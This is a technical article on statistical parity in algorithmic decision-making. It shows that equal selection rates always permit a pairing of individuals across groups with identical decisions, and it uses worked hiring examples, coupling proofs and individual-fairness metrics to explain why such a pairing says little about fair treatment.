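# Statistical parity and matched individuals: when equal selection rates allow identical decisions across groups, and what a fairness audit can conclude

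## Equal rates for groups and equal treatment of individuals

Statistical parity is a fairness criterion for decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and university admission. A decision rule satisfies it when it selects the same share of each group. For example, a bank that approves 30% of the men who apply for a loan must also approve 30% of the women. When a rule does this, one can pair the members of the two groups so that both people in each pair receive the same decision. This pairing shows very little about how the rule treats individuals, because the two people in a pair may have nothing relevant in common.

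De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, proved that such a pairing always exists and presented this as a warning. A company whose decisions satisfy parity can always construct a set of "counterparts" across the groups who receive equal decisions, offer this as evidence of fair treatment, and continue to discriminate against individuals. They call this fair-washing. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Through Matching*, similarly found that every model that satisfies statistical parity exactly has an implicit matching of people across the two groups, whether or not anybody intended one. They add that a model can reach parity "in very undesirable ways".

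### Selection rates and the parity gap

A classifier is a rule that takes what a decision maker knows about a person and returns a label. Here the label is a decision, either 1 for favourable (the person gets the job or the loan) or 0 for unfavourable. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic that anti-discrimination law covers. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, lists race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among the characteristics covered in the United States.

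The selection rate of a group is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. If $\hat{Y}$ stands for the decision, the selection rate of group A is

$$r_A = \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid \text{group A}).$$

Statistical parity holds when two groups have equal selection rates, $r_A = r_B$, and the parity gap is the absolute difference $|r_A - r_B|$. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it equals 1 under parity. *FairBED* (2026) defines parity and the gap this way and adds that the criterion applies regardless of the true labels. Whether an applicant would have repaid the loan or done the job well therefore doesn't affect whether parity holds.

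In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) used a more general measure that also covers decisions with several outcomes, such as which of five credit card offers a website visitor sees. They take the absolute difference between the two groups' rates for each outcome, add these differences and halve the sum. When the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, the two differences are the same size, so the result equals the parity gap.

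*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists equal acceptance rate, demographic parity, group fairness and benchmarking as other names for statistical parity. It also gives an equivalent condition, which is that an observer who learns that a person was selected learns nothing about which group the person belongs to.

Many classifiers compute a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and accept everyone above a threshold. Equal selection rates at one threshold do not guarantee equal rates at another. Suppose a lender's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0.4 to 0.6 in group B. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves half of each group, but with a threshold of 0.7, it approves 30% of A and nobody in B. Comparing average scores, another common measure, would not reveal this difference, because the average is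 0.5 in both groups. Kim and colleagues describe a stronger requirement, that the whole distribution of scores be the same in both groups. A score that meets this requirement gives equal selection rates at any threshold, as long as both groups face the same one.

### Marginal and joint distributions

All of these are conditions on groups. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task at hand be treated similarly. Dwork and colleagues proposed it because they thought parity was inadequate by itself, since parity can hold even when the outcome is blatantly unfair to individuals.

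It is easiest to see how the two requirements come apart in a case without any algorithm. Two school classes have ten pupils each, and seven pupils in each class pass an exam. Did the pupil at desk 3 in the first class get the same result as the pupil at desk 3 in the second? The pass rates do not settle it. How the results are spread within each class, taken alone, is a marginal distribution. How they fall together within pairs, here pairs of pupils with the same desk number, is the joint distribution. Four different joint distributions fit the same two pass rates:

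| Both pass | Only the first class's pupil passes | Only the second class's pupil passes | Both fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 pairs | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 pairs | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 pairs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 pairs | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A discordant pair is one whose two members got different results. The top row has six discordant pairs and the bottom row has none. Six is the most these pass rates allow, because only three pupils in each class failed, so at least four pairs must consist of two passes. When both pass rates are 50%, the number of discordant pairs can be as low as zero or as high as ten.

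The joint distribution also depends on how people are paired. If the teacher of the second class reseats her pupils, the number of discordant pairs can change even though no pupil's result has changed. So whether "matched" people received the same decision depends on both the decisions and the matching.

Mathematicians call a rule that pairs up two groups a coupling. De Lara and colleagues describe it as a random matching, and compare it to a plan for moving each bit of one pile of sand to form a second pile. A coupling uses up each group exactly, with nobody left over or counted twice. It can split people into fractions, which allows for groups of different sizes. If A has ten people and B has twenty, for example, each person in A can have two partners at half weight each. An agreeing pairing is a coupling in which both members of every pair receive the same decision.

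### Twenty applicants and two classifiers

Groups A and B each have ten job applicants, one at each test score from 1 to 10. Classifier F accepts applicants with scores 6 to 10 in both groups. Classifier G accepts applicants with scores 6 to 10 in group A and 1 to 5 in group B.

| | Classifier F | Classifier G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate in A | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate in B | 50% | 50% |
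| Parity gap | 0 | 0 |
| Impact ratio | 1 | 1 |
| Average score of those accepted in A | 8 | 8 |
| Average score of those accepted in B | 8 | 3 |
| Discordant pairs, out of the ten pairs with equal scores | 0 | 10 |

The first four rows are the same for F and G, and so is any other statistic computed from selection rates. *Classification* shows that with two groups, three probabilities are enough to determine whether the rates are equal. For a person drawn at random from the whole pool, these are the probabilities of being an accepted member of A, of being an accepted member of B, and of being in A, accepted or not. They are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 under both F and G, so no calculation that uses only these three numbers can distinguish the two classifiers.

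F and G differ when applicants with equal scores are paired. Under F, both members of every pair receive the same decision. Both applicants with a 10 get the job, for example, and both applicants with a 1 do not. Under G, all ten pairs are discordant. The applicant from A with a 10 gets the job and the applicant from B with a 10 does not, while of the two applicants with a 1, only the one from B gets it. Because G selects the same number of applicants from each group, there must also be a pairing in which both members of every pair receive the same decision. One such pairing matches A's 6 through 10 with B's 1 through 5, in order, and A's 1 through 5 with B's 6 through 10. The two scores in every pair are then five points apart.

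G also puts the applicant with a 1 ahead of the applicant with a 10 in group B. The applicant with a 10 could complain about that without mentioning group A.

An auditor could detect G's unequal treatment by comparing selection rates within narrower groups. Among applicants who scored 6 or more, G accepts everyone in A and no one in B. Dwork and colleagues point out that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets. They describe how an advertiser could exploit this by showing an advertisement to the members of one group who are likely to want the product and to the members of the other who are not. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed comparing selection rates only among people who turn out to have the favourable outcome, such as those who repay their loans. If a score of 6 or more marks the applicants who would do the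 job well, G fails that test by the widest possible margin, with rates of 100% in A and 0% in B. But both comparisons require data beyond the overall selection rates, either the scores or a record of how people later performed.

### How an employer can arrive at classifier G

G can arise without anyone designing it. Hardt and colleagues observe that parity permits a decision maker to accept qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match, and that this can happen naturally when there is little or no training data for one of the groups. Lack of information alone would usually produce a less extreme result than G. If an employer can read the applications from A but not those from B, and so picks five people from B at random, then on average five of the ten pairs with equal scores will be discordant, which is halfway between F and G.

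To get all ten, the employer has to rely on something that means opposite things in the two groups. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which the most talented students in one group go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while in the other group it is the reverse. Suppose the twenty applicants follow this pattern, so that those with scores 6 to 10 in A and 1 to 5 in B studied finance, and the employer never sees the test scores. An employer who hires everyone with a finance degree and ignores group membership then makes exactly the same decisions as classifier G. Ignoring group membership causes the problem here, because the employer would need to know an applicant's group to interpret the degree correctly.

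Such decisions can also distort later ones. *Classification* imagines a company that hires carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, at the same rate. The second group's hires then perform worse, which gives the company a track record that seems to justify discriminating against that group. Dwork and colleagues call the deliberate version a self-fulfilling prophecy. Citing a private communication, they report that something like it apparently happens where auditors check that firms interview enough minority candidates but check less carefully whether firms invite the best ones. *Classification* compares its hypothetical to the "glass cliff", the finding that struggling firms are more likely to appoint women and people of color as chief executive. The resemblance is fairly loose, since that research concerns the firm's condition at the time of the appointment, not careless selection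 at equal rates.

### The test score as a measure of merit

The comparison of F and G treats the test score as the measure of merit. F looks fair and G looks unfair because we assume that two applicants with the same score do not differ in any way that matters for the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains why such assumptions can be disputed. Suppose a lender rejects a Black applicant and approves a white applicant with a higher income. One could say the applicants are not alike because their incomes differ, or one could hold that income partly constitutes race, in which case they may be alike after all. The maxim "treat like cases alike" is compatible with both answers. *Classification* reports a related criticism, that many of the outcomes developers train classifiers to predict reflect existing inequality and injustice and so are poor measures of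 merit.

If the applicants in B had gone to worse schools, for example, a 5 in B might indicate as much ability as a 7 in A, and applicants with equal scores would be the wrong ones to compare. G would still be hard to defend, because it selects the lowest scorers in B over the highest, but the assessment of less extreme classifiers could easily change.

F can satisfy parity and treat equal scores equally with a single cut-off because the two groups in the example have exactly the same scores. Kim and colleagues note that individual fairness does not ensure group fairness when the groups differ significantly. If every applicant in B had scored 5 or below, F would still give the same decision to any two people with the same score, but it would accept nobody from B.

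## Why equal selection rates guarantee an agreeing pairing

Classifier G has an agreeing pairing even though it gives opposite decisions to applicants with equal scores. Such a pairing exists whenever the two groups' selection rates are equal, regardless of test scores, and anyone with the list of decisions can write one down.

### The exact definition of a coupling

Suppose group A has $n$ members and group B has $m$. A coupling is a table of weights with a row for each member of A and a column for each member of B. The entry $\pi(i,j)$ is the share of the total weight that falls on the pair made up of person $i$ from A and person $j$ from B. No entry is negative, and

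$$\sum_{j} \pi(i,j) = \frac{1}{n} \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_{i} \pi(i,j) = \frac{1}{m} \ \text{ for every } j.$$

The condition on the left gives every member of A the same total weight, and the one on the right does the same for B. In a one-to-one pairing of ten people with ten others, ten entries equal 1/10 and the other ninety are zero. At the opposite extreme, every entry equals $1/(nm)$, so each person is paired with everyone in the other group, which amounts to pairing people at random. This also satisfies the definition, but De Lara and colleagues call it the trivial coupling and describe it as "not intuitively justifiable", because knowing one member of a pair reveals nothing about the other.

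For large populations with continuous characteristics, such as income, a probability distribution over pairs replaces the table. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the distributions of characteristics in the two groups, a coupling $\pi$ must satisfy

$$\pi(C \times \mathbb{R}^d) = \mu_A(C), \qquad \pi(\mathbb{R}^d \times D) = \mu_B(D)$$

for all sets of characteristics $C$ and $D$, where $d$ is the number of characteristics. In other words, if you draw a pair at random and look only at the member from A, you see a random member of A, and likewise for B. The definition doesn't require partners to resemble each other in any way.

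### The proof

If a classifier satisfies statistical parity, there is a coupling under which the two members of a pair receive the same decision with probability 1. This result is Proposition 19 in the preprint by De Lara and colleagues and Proposition 20 in the version that the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2024.

The proof constructs the coupling directly. Let $r$ be the common selection rate, strictly between 0 and 1. Start with the random pairing, in which every entry is $1/(nm)$. Delete every discordant pair and scale up the rest:

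$$\pi(i,j) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{nm} \cdot \dfrac{1}{r} & \text{if the classifier accepts both } i \text{ and } j, \\[2mm] \dfrac{1}{nm} \cdot \dfrac{1}{1-r} & \text{if it rejects both,} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Under random pairing, both people are accepted in a share $r^2$ of the pairs. In an agreeing pairing this share must be $r$, so we scale these pairs by $1/r$. For the same reason, we scale the pairs in which both people are rejected by $1/(1-r)$.

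It remains to check that this is a coupling. Take an accepted member of A. Her partners are the $rm$ accepted members of B, each with weight $1/(nmr)$, so her total weight is

$$rm \cdot \frac{1}{nmr} = \frac{1}{n},$$

as the definition requires. A rejected member of A has $(1-r)m$ partners with weight $1/(nm(1-r))$ each, which again adds up to $1/n$. The calculation for members of B is the same with $n$ and $m$ exchanged. Finally, the accepted pairs have a total weight of $rn \cdot rm / (nmr) = r$ and the rejected pairs have $1-r$. These add up to 1, so no weight is left for discordant pairs.

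We use parity only once, to write the number of accepted people in B as $rm$, with the same $r$ as in the scaling factor. If the rates were different, $p$ in A and $q$ in B, and we divided by $p$, each accepted member of A would have total weight $q/(np)$, so the table would not be a coupling.

De Lara and colleagues write the construction for any finite number of possible decisions. If $h(x,A)$ is the decision for a member of A with characteristics $x$, and $p_y$ is the share of each group that receives decision $y$, their coupling is

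$$d\pi(x,x') = \sum_{y} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{h(x,A)=y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{h(x',B)=y\}}{p_y}\; d\mu_A(x)\, d\mu_B(x').$$

$\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The sum must leave out any decision $y$ that nobody receives, because $p_y$ is zero for that decision. With such decisions left out, the sum also covers a rule that accepts everyone or no one.

For classifier G, $n = m = 10$ and $r = 1/2$, so each permitted pair has weight $1/100 \div 1/2 = 1/50$. The applicant from A with a score of 10 is paired with the five applicants from B with scores 1 to 5, and her weight is split equally among them. The applicant from A with a score of 1 is paired with the applicants from B with scores 6 to 10. The total weight is split equally between the 25 accepted pairs and the 25 rejected pairs.

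One can also avoid fractions here by matching the five accepted applicants in A one-to-one with the five in B, and doing the same for the rejected applicants. There are $5! \times 5! = 14{,}400$ ways to do this, or one in 252 of the $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible one-to-one pairings. Classifiers F and G, like any rule that accepts five people from each group of ten, have this same number of agreeing pairings. F differs in that its agreeing pairings include the one that matches applicants with equal scores.

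### From agreement back to parity

The converse also holds. In Proposition 18 of the preprint (19 in the journal), De Lara and colleagues show that a classifier satisfies statistical parity if it gives the same decision to both members of every pair under even one coupling. Each member of A has total weight $1/n$, so the weights of all pairs whose member from A is accepted sum to A's selection rate. Likewise, the weights of all pairs whose member from B is accepted sum to B's selection rate. If no pair is discordant, both sums run over the same pairs, so the rates are equal.

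Statistical parity therefore holds exactly when an agreeing pairing exists. But parity doesn't guarantee agreement under a coupling that was fixed in advance. De Lara and colleagues give an example with a single characteristic $x$ that follows the same bell curve, centered at zero, in both groups. The coupling matches each person at $x$ with a person at $-x$, and the classifier accepts everyone whose $x$ is positive. It accepts half of each group, but the two members of a pair always receive opposite decisions, except when $x$ is exactly zero, which has probability zero. The coupling in their example comes from a causal model, but the calculation would be the same for any other source.

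The converse holds even for a bad pairing, such as one based on a mistaken causal model. If a decision maker treats both members of each pair the same way, the result will still satisfy parity, as long as the pairing covers everyone in both groups. A failure of parity would therefore rule out agreement under every such pairing, but we can't tell from parity alone whether the pairing someone had in mind was sensible.

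### Unequal and multiple groups

The proof does not assume that $n = m$, so the fractional pairing agrees perfectly even when the groups differ in size and cannot be matched one-to-one. Suppose A has four members and B has six, and the classifier accepts half of each. Every permitted pair then has weight $1/24 \div 1/2 = 1/12$. An accepted member of A has three partners, for a total weight of 1/4, and an accepted member of B has two, for a total of 1/6.

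Unequal group sizes can also make exact parity arithmetically impossible. If A has seven people and B has ten, the possible selection rates are sevenths in A and tenths in B, which are equal only when the rule accepts nobody or everybody. Real data will therefore often have a small parity gap even when a decision maker has done everything possible to remove it, so it is useful to know what a small gap implies about pairs.

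With several groups, De Lara and colleagues use a separate coupling for each pair of groups. They also require the coupling from B to A to be the one from A to B with rows and columns exchanged, so five groups need ten couplings. Under exact parity, a simpler procedure covers every pair of groups at once. With probability $r$, it draws one accepted person from each group, and otherwise it draws one rejected person from each. Everyone drawn together has received the same decision, so any two of them form an agreeing pair.

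### How many pairs can be discordant

Now suppose the selection rates are $p$ in A and $q$ in B, not necessarily equal. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which both people are accepted. The two rates then determine the rest of the joint distribution:

| | B member accepted | B member rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A member accepted | $a$ | $p - a$ |
| A member rejected | $q - a$ | $1 - p - q + a$ |

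None of these shares can be negative, so $a$ is at most the smaller of $p$ and $q$, and at least the larger of 0 and $p + q - 1$. The share of discordant pairs is $p + q - 2a$. Substituting the two limits for $a$ gives

$$|p - q| \;\le\; \text{share of discordant pairs} \;\le\; \min(p + q,\; 2 - p - q).$$

If A's rate is ten percentage points higher than B's, at least ten percent of A are accepted people who can't be paired with an accepted person in B, so at least ten percent of pairs must be discordant. This explains the lower limit. The upper limit holds because every discordant pair contains one accepted and one rejected person, so the number of discordant pairs can't exceed the total number of accepted people or the total number of rejected people across both groups. Every value in between is possible too, because the two extreme couplings can be mixed in any proportion. If people can't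 be split, the number of discordant pairs changes in steps of two, as it did for the two school classes.

With rates of 60% and 50%, the possibilities look like this:

| Pairing | Both accepted | Only A's member accepted | Only B's member accepted | Both rejected | Discordant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest discordant pairs | 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Random | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
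| Most discordant pairs | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% | 90% |

If both rates are 50%, discordance can range from 0% to 100%, and random pairing again gives 50%. In this example, closing a ten-point parity gap does not change the discordance under random pairing. It lowers the minimum and raises the maximum by ten points each.

So the parity gap is the share of discordant pairs under the most favorable pairing. A gap of 2% means that some pairing has only 2% discordant pairs, but there may be no other reason to choose that pairing. The same range applies if the pairing is fixed and the individual decisions are unknown, as with the pupils paired by desk number.

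### More than two possible decisions

The lower limit is a special case of a general theorem about the total variation distance between two distributions. This distance is the halved sum of differences that Dwork and colleagues used for decisions with several outcomes. Angel and Spinka (2019), in *Pairwise optimal coupling of multiple random variables*, state that some coupling makes the probability of disagreement equal to the total variation distance, and that no coupling makes it smaller. They remark that the theorem could be called folklore, and cite a history that traces it to the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin in the 1930s.

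Suppose a bank makes one of three credit card offers to each customer. Group A receives them in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%, and group B in the proportions 40%, 40% and 20%. At most 40% of pairs can agree on the first offer, because only 40% of B received it. At most 30% can agree on the second and 20% on the third, so at least 10% of pairs must disagree. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) gives the general rule that, in any coupling with the fewest disagreements, the share of pairs that agree on an outcome equals the smaller of the two groups' rates for it. The paper also notes that there can be more than one such coupling. For example, the bank could match any customer in A who received the first offer with any customer in B who received it.

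Dwork and colleagues say that a rule satisfies parity "up to bias $\epsilon$" when the total variation distance is at most $\epsilon$. By the theorem, this holds exactly when some coupling has at most a share $\epsilon$ of discordant pairs. This extends the equivalence between parity and an agreeing pairing to approximate parity.

With three or more groups, a single matching can always give every two groups their best pairing if the decisions are yes/no, though this may not be possible for other kinds of decisions. The matching lines up each group with the accepted people first and pairs people by their position in the line. If the selection rates are 60%, 50% and 30%, the share of discordant pairs is 10% between the first and second groups, 20% between the second and third, and 30% between the first and third, which is the minimum for each.

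With more outcomes this can fail, as Angel and Spinka show with an example restated here in terms of credit cards. Half of group A receives offer 1 and half offer 2, half of B receives 1 and half 3, and half of C receives 2 and half 3. Any two groups, taken alone, can be paired so that 50% of the pairs are discordant. But no offer goes to members of all three groups, so in a team with one person from each group, at least two of the three pairs must be discordant. The average discordance is then at least two thirds. Angel and Spinka also prove that for any collection of groups, a single coupling can keep the discordance between any two groups at or below $2d/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between those two. For $d = 50\%$ this is two thirds, as in the example, and for $d = 10\%$ it is about 18%. Under exact parity, $d$ and the bound are both zero, so the problem disappears.

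### Low selection rates

When few people are selected, even the worst pairing has few discordant pairs. If an employer hires 2% of each group, at most 4% of pairs can be discordant. At 4%, every person hired has a partner whom the employer rejected, and the other 96% of pairs agree only because both members were rejected.

It therefore makes sense to report discordance relative to the people selected as well. Each discordant pair contains exactly one selected person, so if $D$ is the share of discordant pairs, the share of selected people with a rejected partner is

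$$\frac{D}{p+q}.$$

This counts each selected person by their weight within their own group. With selection rates of 2%, random pairing gives $D = 3.92\%$, and 98% of those selected have a rejected partner. With rates of 50%, that share is 50%. At very high selection rates, $D$ is small because few people are rejected, so one should divide by the share rejected, $2-p-q$.

The correction matters even under the most favorable pairing, where $D = |p-q|$. Rates of 52% and 50% and rates of 3% and 1% both produce a parity gap of two percentage points. In the former case about 2% of those selected have a rejected partner, and in the latter case half do. This figure depends only on the impact ratio. If the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is $\rho$, then

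$$\frac{|p-q|}{p+q} = \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

With an impact ratio of 0.8, one in nine selected people has a rejected partner even in the best pairing, however high or low the selection rates are.

Overlooking this leads to a mistake in a proposition by Dwork and colleagues. They state that if a rule satisfies parity up to bias $\epsilon$, an observer who sees someone's outcome will find the two groups equally likely, to within $\epsilon$. But suppose two groups of equal size have selection rates of 3% and 1%, so $\epsilon$ is 2%. A selected person then has a 75% chance of being from the first group and a 25% chance of being from the second, a difference of 50 percentage points. The claim holds under exact parity when the groups are the same size. The proposition's other claim, that the groups' rates for any set of outcomes differ by at most $\epsilon$, is correct.

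### Pairing people by their scores

So far a pair either agreed or it didn't. If a model produces scores, one can also ask how far apart the scores of two partners are. Kim and colleagues measure this with what they call matched demographic parity. They start from a transport map, which is a rule $T$ that assigns each member of A a partner in B in such a way that the partners, taken together, have the same distribution of characteristics as B. For a score $f$ between 0 and 1, the measure is the average difference between partners:

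$$\Delta_{\text{MDP}}(f,T) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(X,A) - f(T(X),B)\big|,$$

where $X$ is a random member of A. A value of 0 means that partners always have equal scores.

The measure depends on how the map pairs people. Suppose three people in A have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and three in B have 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. If we match them in order, partners differ by 0.1 on average. If we match 0.2 with 0.4, 0.5 with 0.3 and 0.9 with 0.8, the average is about 0.17. Kim and colleagues show that when the groups are the same size and have no ties, matching people in order of their scores always gives the lowest value. For groups of different sizes, they allow fractional partners and find the best ones with linear programming, a standard optimization method.

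Two theorems connect this measure to parity. By Theorem 3.7, if partners' scores differ by at most $\delta$ on average under some transport map, then the groups' average scores differ by at most $\delta$. The same bound holds for the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions, which is the smallest average difference between partners' scores under any coupling. This result is the counterpart of the converse above, and the reason is similar. A bound that holds for one coupling also holds for the best one.

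Theorem 3.3 goes in the other direction. If the total variation distance between the two score distributions is at most $\delta$, there is a transport map under which partners' scores differ by at most $2\delta$ on average. The proof divides the range of scores into intervals of length $\delta$ and matches as many people as possible within each interval. These partners' scores differ by at most $\delta$. It then matches the remaining people arbitrarily. They make up at most a share $\delta$ of each group, and no two scores differ by more than 1, so each step contributes at most $\delta$ to the average difference.

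The factor of 2 comes from requiring the pairing to be a map. A coupling can give partners exactly equal scores in all but a share $\delta$ of pairs, and the remaining pairs contribute at most $\delta$. Kim and colleagues prove this better bound for finite groups in their appendix.

The two theorems are not exact opposites, because they use different distances. Suppose everyone in A has a score of 0.49 and everyone in B has 0.51. Partners' scores differ by only 0.02 under any map, but the distributions have no score in common, so their total variation distance is 1. If the decision maker accepts everyone above 0.5, the parity gap is 100%. A low value of matched demographic parity for scores therefore doesn't ensure even approximate parity in decisions based on a cut-off.

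Parity at a cut-off also does not imply that partners have similar scores. In the earlier lender example, scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0.4 to 0.6 in group B. Matching applicants in order of score pairs a score of $x$ in A with a score of $0.4 + 0.2x$ in B. At a cut-off of 0.5, both partners in every pair receive the same decision, but their scores differ by 0.2 on average, and no other coupling gives a smaller average difference. If the lender raises the cut-off to 0.7, partners receive different decisions in 30% of the pairs.

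### When a map is not enough

Kim and colleagues state an exact version of Theorem 3.3. Their Proposition 3.1 says that if the two groups have identical score distributions, there is a transport map under which partners have exactly equal scores. They assume that the characteristics in each group follow a continuous distribution, so no single value has positive probability. The proposition is false in general. They derive it by setting $\delta = 0$ in the theorem, but the theorem's proof cuts the scores into intervals of length $\delta$, which is impossible when $\delta$ is zero.

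Here is a counterexample. Members of both groups have one characteristic, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model gives a member of A with characteristic $x$ the score $x$, and a member of B with characteristic $y$ the score $|2y - 1|$. The scores are then spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. For each score in A there is one value of the characteristic, but for each score in B there are two, one in the upper half and one in the lower half:

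$$y = \frac{1+x}{2} \quad \text{or} \quad y = \frac{1-x}{2}.$$

A map that keeps scores equal must send each $x$ to one of these two values. To reproduce the distribution in B, it must send exactly half of the people in every interval of $x$ to the upper value. No set contains exactly half of every interval, because by Lebesgue's density theorem, the share of an interval that belongs to the set approaches either 0 or 1 as the interval shrinks around almost any point. So no such map exists.

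A coupling handles this by pairing each $x$ with both partners at half weight. The two scores in each pair are then equal, and the pairing uses all of the weight in both groups.

Maps can make the differences between partners' scores as small as we like, but no map makes them all zero. Suppose we cut the range of $x$ into 25 blocks of width 0.04. Within each block, we spread the lower half of the people over all the block's upper values of $y$, and the upper half over all its lower values. Partners' scores then differ by 0.01 on average and never by more than 0.02. With more blocks the differences shrink towards zero, which is why Theorem 3.3 can hold for every positive $\delta$ while the exact version fails.

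In this example, sending $y$ to $|2y-1|$ does give a map from B to A. But it is easy to rule out a map in either direction by having each low score come from two values in B and each high score from two values in A.

The same problem affects the fair matching function, which Kim and colleagues define as the map with the lowest average score difference. They cite a theorem by Brenier to show that exactly one such map exists. As De Lara and colleagues state it, that theorem is about minimizing the squared distance between people's characteristics, and it doesn't carry over to differences in scores. The counterexample shows that there may be no best map, and when many people share a score, there are usually many best maps. Finite groups always have a best coupling, but it may not be the only one.

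This is a repairable error, and I would not expect it to matter much in practice: replacing "map" with "coupling" makes the proposition true.

Even the original wording is correct for yes/no decisions. If characteristics are continuous, there is a map from the accepted members of A to the accepted members of B and another from the rejected members of A to the rejected members of B. Together they form an exact transport map. For example, a continuous version of classifier G accepts members of A above 0.5 and members of B below 0.5, so the map can send each accepted $x$ to $x - 0.5$ and each rejected $x$ to $x + 0.5$. The difficulty arises only when there are infinitely many different scores to match.

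### Decisions that involve chance

De Lara and colleagues restrict their results to classifiers whose decisions depend only on a person's characteristics and group. Some decision makers use lotteries, though. Dwork and colleagues define parity for rules that give each person a probability of each outcome, and they compare the average probabilities between groups.

Equal average chances of acceptance do not ensure that people can be paired with others who have the same chance. Suppose everyone in A has a 50% chance of acceptance, while half of B is certain of acceptance and the other half is certain of rejection. The average is 50% in both groups, but every possible pair consists of someone with a 50% chance and someone with a chance of either 0% or 100%. If we treat the chances as scores, partners therefore differ by 0.5 under every coupling. In any pairing drawn up before the lottery, half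 the pairs will also be discordant on average, since each member of A has a 50% chance of getting the same decision as her partner.

Once the lottery is over, the decisions are fixed, and the original proof applies to them if the realized selection rates are equal. Those rates can differ by chance. If A has ten members and each tosses a separate coin, exactly five will be accepted only about 25% of the time. A lottery that draws exactly five names avoids this problem.

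To guarantee agreement in general, we have to pair the coin tosses as well as the people. We can give each person a random number between 0 and 1 and accept those whose number is below their chance of acceptance. If we count this number among a person's characteristics, those characteristics fully determine the decision, and the construction from the proof works as before.

Partners can receive different decisions much less often if they share a random number. If their chances of selection are $a$ and $b$, their decisions differ with probability $a + b - 2ab$ when they have separate random numbers and $|a - b|$ when they share one. Two people with a 50% chance each therefore receive different decisions half the time with separate numbers, but never with a shared one. When the chances have the same distribution in both groups, a decision maker can pair people with equal chances in advance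 and use one random number for each pair, so that both partners always receive the same decision.

In the example with a lottery in A and certain decisions in B, sharing random numbers doesn't help because B's decisions don't depend on them. Every pair agrees only if we choose partners according to the result of the draw. A member of A then has partners from the accepted half of B if she wins and from the rejected half if she loses, so nobody can name her partners before the draw.

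## Similarity: whether the paired people are alike

Classifiers F and G both have agreeing pairings, so telling them apart requires a measure of how alike the partners are. Dwork and colleagues use a similarity metric, which gives any two people $x$ and $y$ a distance $d(x,y)$ for the task at hand. The distance is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero between a person and herself. Some of their results also need the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one person to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

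They then require that two people's chances of a favorable decision differ by no more than the distance between them. If $M(x)$ is the chance that a classifier accepts $x$, this means

$$|M(x) - M(y)| \le d(x,y) \quad \text{for every two people } x \text{ and } y.$$

The Lipschitz condition requires that two people's chances of a good outcome differ by no more than the distance a similarity metric assigns between them. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) illustrates this with two college applicants from the same school who have similar grades and test scores, so the metric places them 0.01 apart. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the metric ignores wealth. If an algorithm gives them admission chances of 0.9 and 0.7, it violates the condition, because the difference of 0.2 is more than 0.01.

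The condition applies within groups as well as across them, and it leaves the decision maker a lot of freedom. Dwork and colleagues point out that under a metric based on creditworthiness, one advertiser could target people with good credit and another people with poor credit. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition, so there is always at least one permitted rule, and they propose choosing the permitted rule that best serves the decision maker. For a finite population, linear programming can find that rule.

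When few people are selected, the difference between two applicants' chances can be misleading. An applicant with a 2% chance is twice as likely to be selected as one with a 1% chance, but their chances differ by only 0.01. Dwork and colleagues offer a second version of the condition that uses the logarithm of the ratio between the chances instead. That logarithm is about 0.69 here, so the distance between the two applicants would have to be at least 0.69.

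### Hard cut-offs

Let the distance between two of the twenty job applicants be the difference between their test scores, divided by 9, so that applicants with a 1 and a 10 are at distance 1. G breaks the condition as badly as possible, since it gives opposite decisions to applicants with the same score, who are at distance 0. F also breaks it, because an applicant with a 6 is certain to get the job and an applicant with a 5 is certain not to. Their chances differ by 1, which is more than their distance of 1/9.

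Any rule with a hard cut-off has this problem. Without a lottery, each person's chance of acceptance is 0 or 1, so every accepted person must be at distance 1 or more from every rejected person. Fleisher reports a parallel argument by Johnson and Jordan that a legal principle of treating like cases alike, if stated in terms of distances, would forbid a minimum driving age.

A graded lottery avoids the problem. If an applicant with score $s$ has a chance of $(s-1)/9$, the condition holds for every pair, and the employer still hires half of each group on average. But the average score of those hired falls from 8 to about 7.3, and an applicant with a 9 can be rejected while one with a 2 is hired. Many employers, and probably many applicants, would consider that less fair than F.

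One could instead change the metric so that people with equal scores are at distance 0 and everyone else is at distance 1. F then satisfies the condition and G does not. This seems closer to most people's objection to G, but a 5 and a 6 no longer count as nearly alike. One could also measure how serious the violations are. Among pairs with one applicant from each group and opposite decisions, the difference in treatment exceeds the original distance by an average of 0.44 under F and 0.82 under G.

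### Who the partners are in Dwork and colleagues' three cases

The three cases discussed earlier, which Dwork and colleagues raise against parity, each have an agreeing pairing. Comparing the partners shows what went wrong in each case.

In the first case, where the employer hires finance graduates, an agreeing pairing matches strong finance graduates from one group with weak ones from the other, and weak scientists from the first group with strong ones from the second. Partners can have the same degree, so a metric based on field of study would put them at distance zero, but a metric based on ability would put them far apart.

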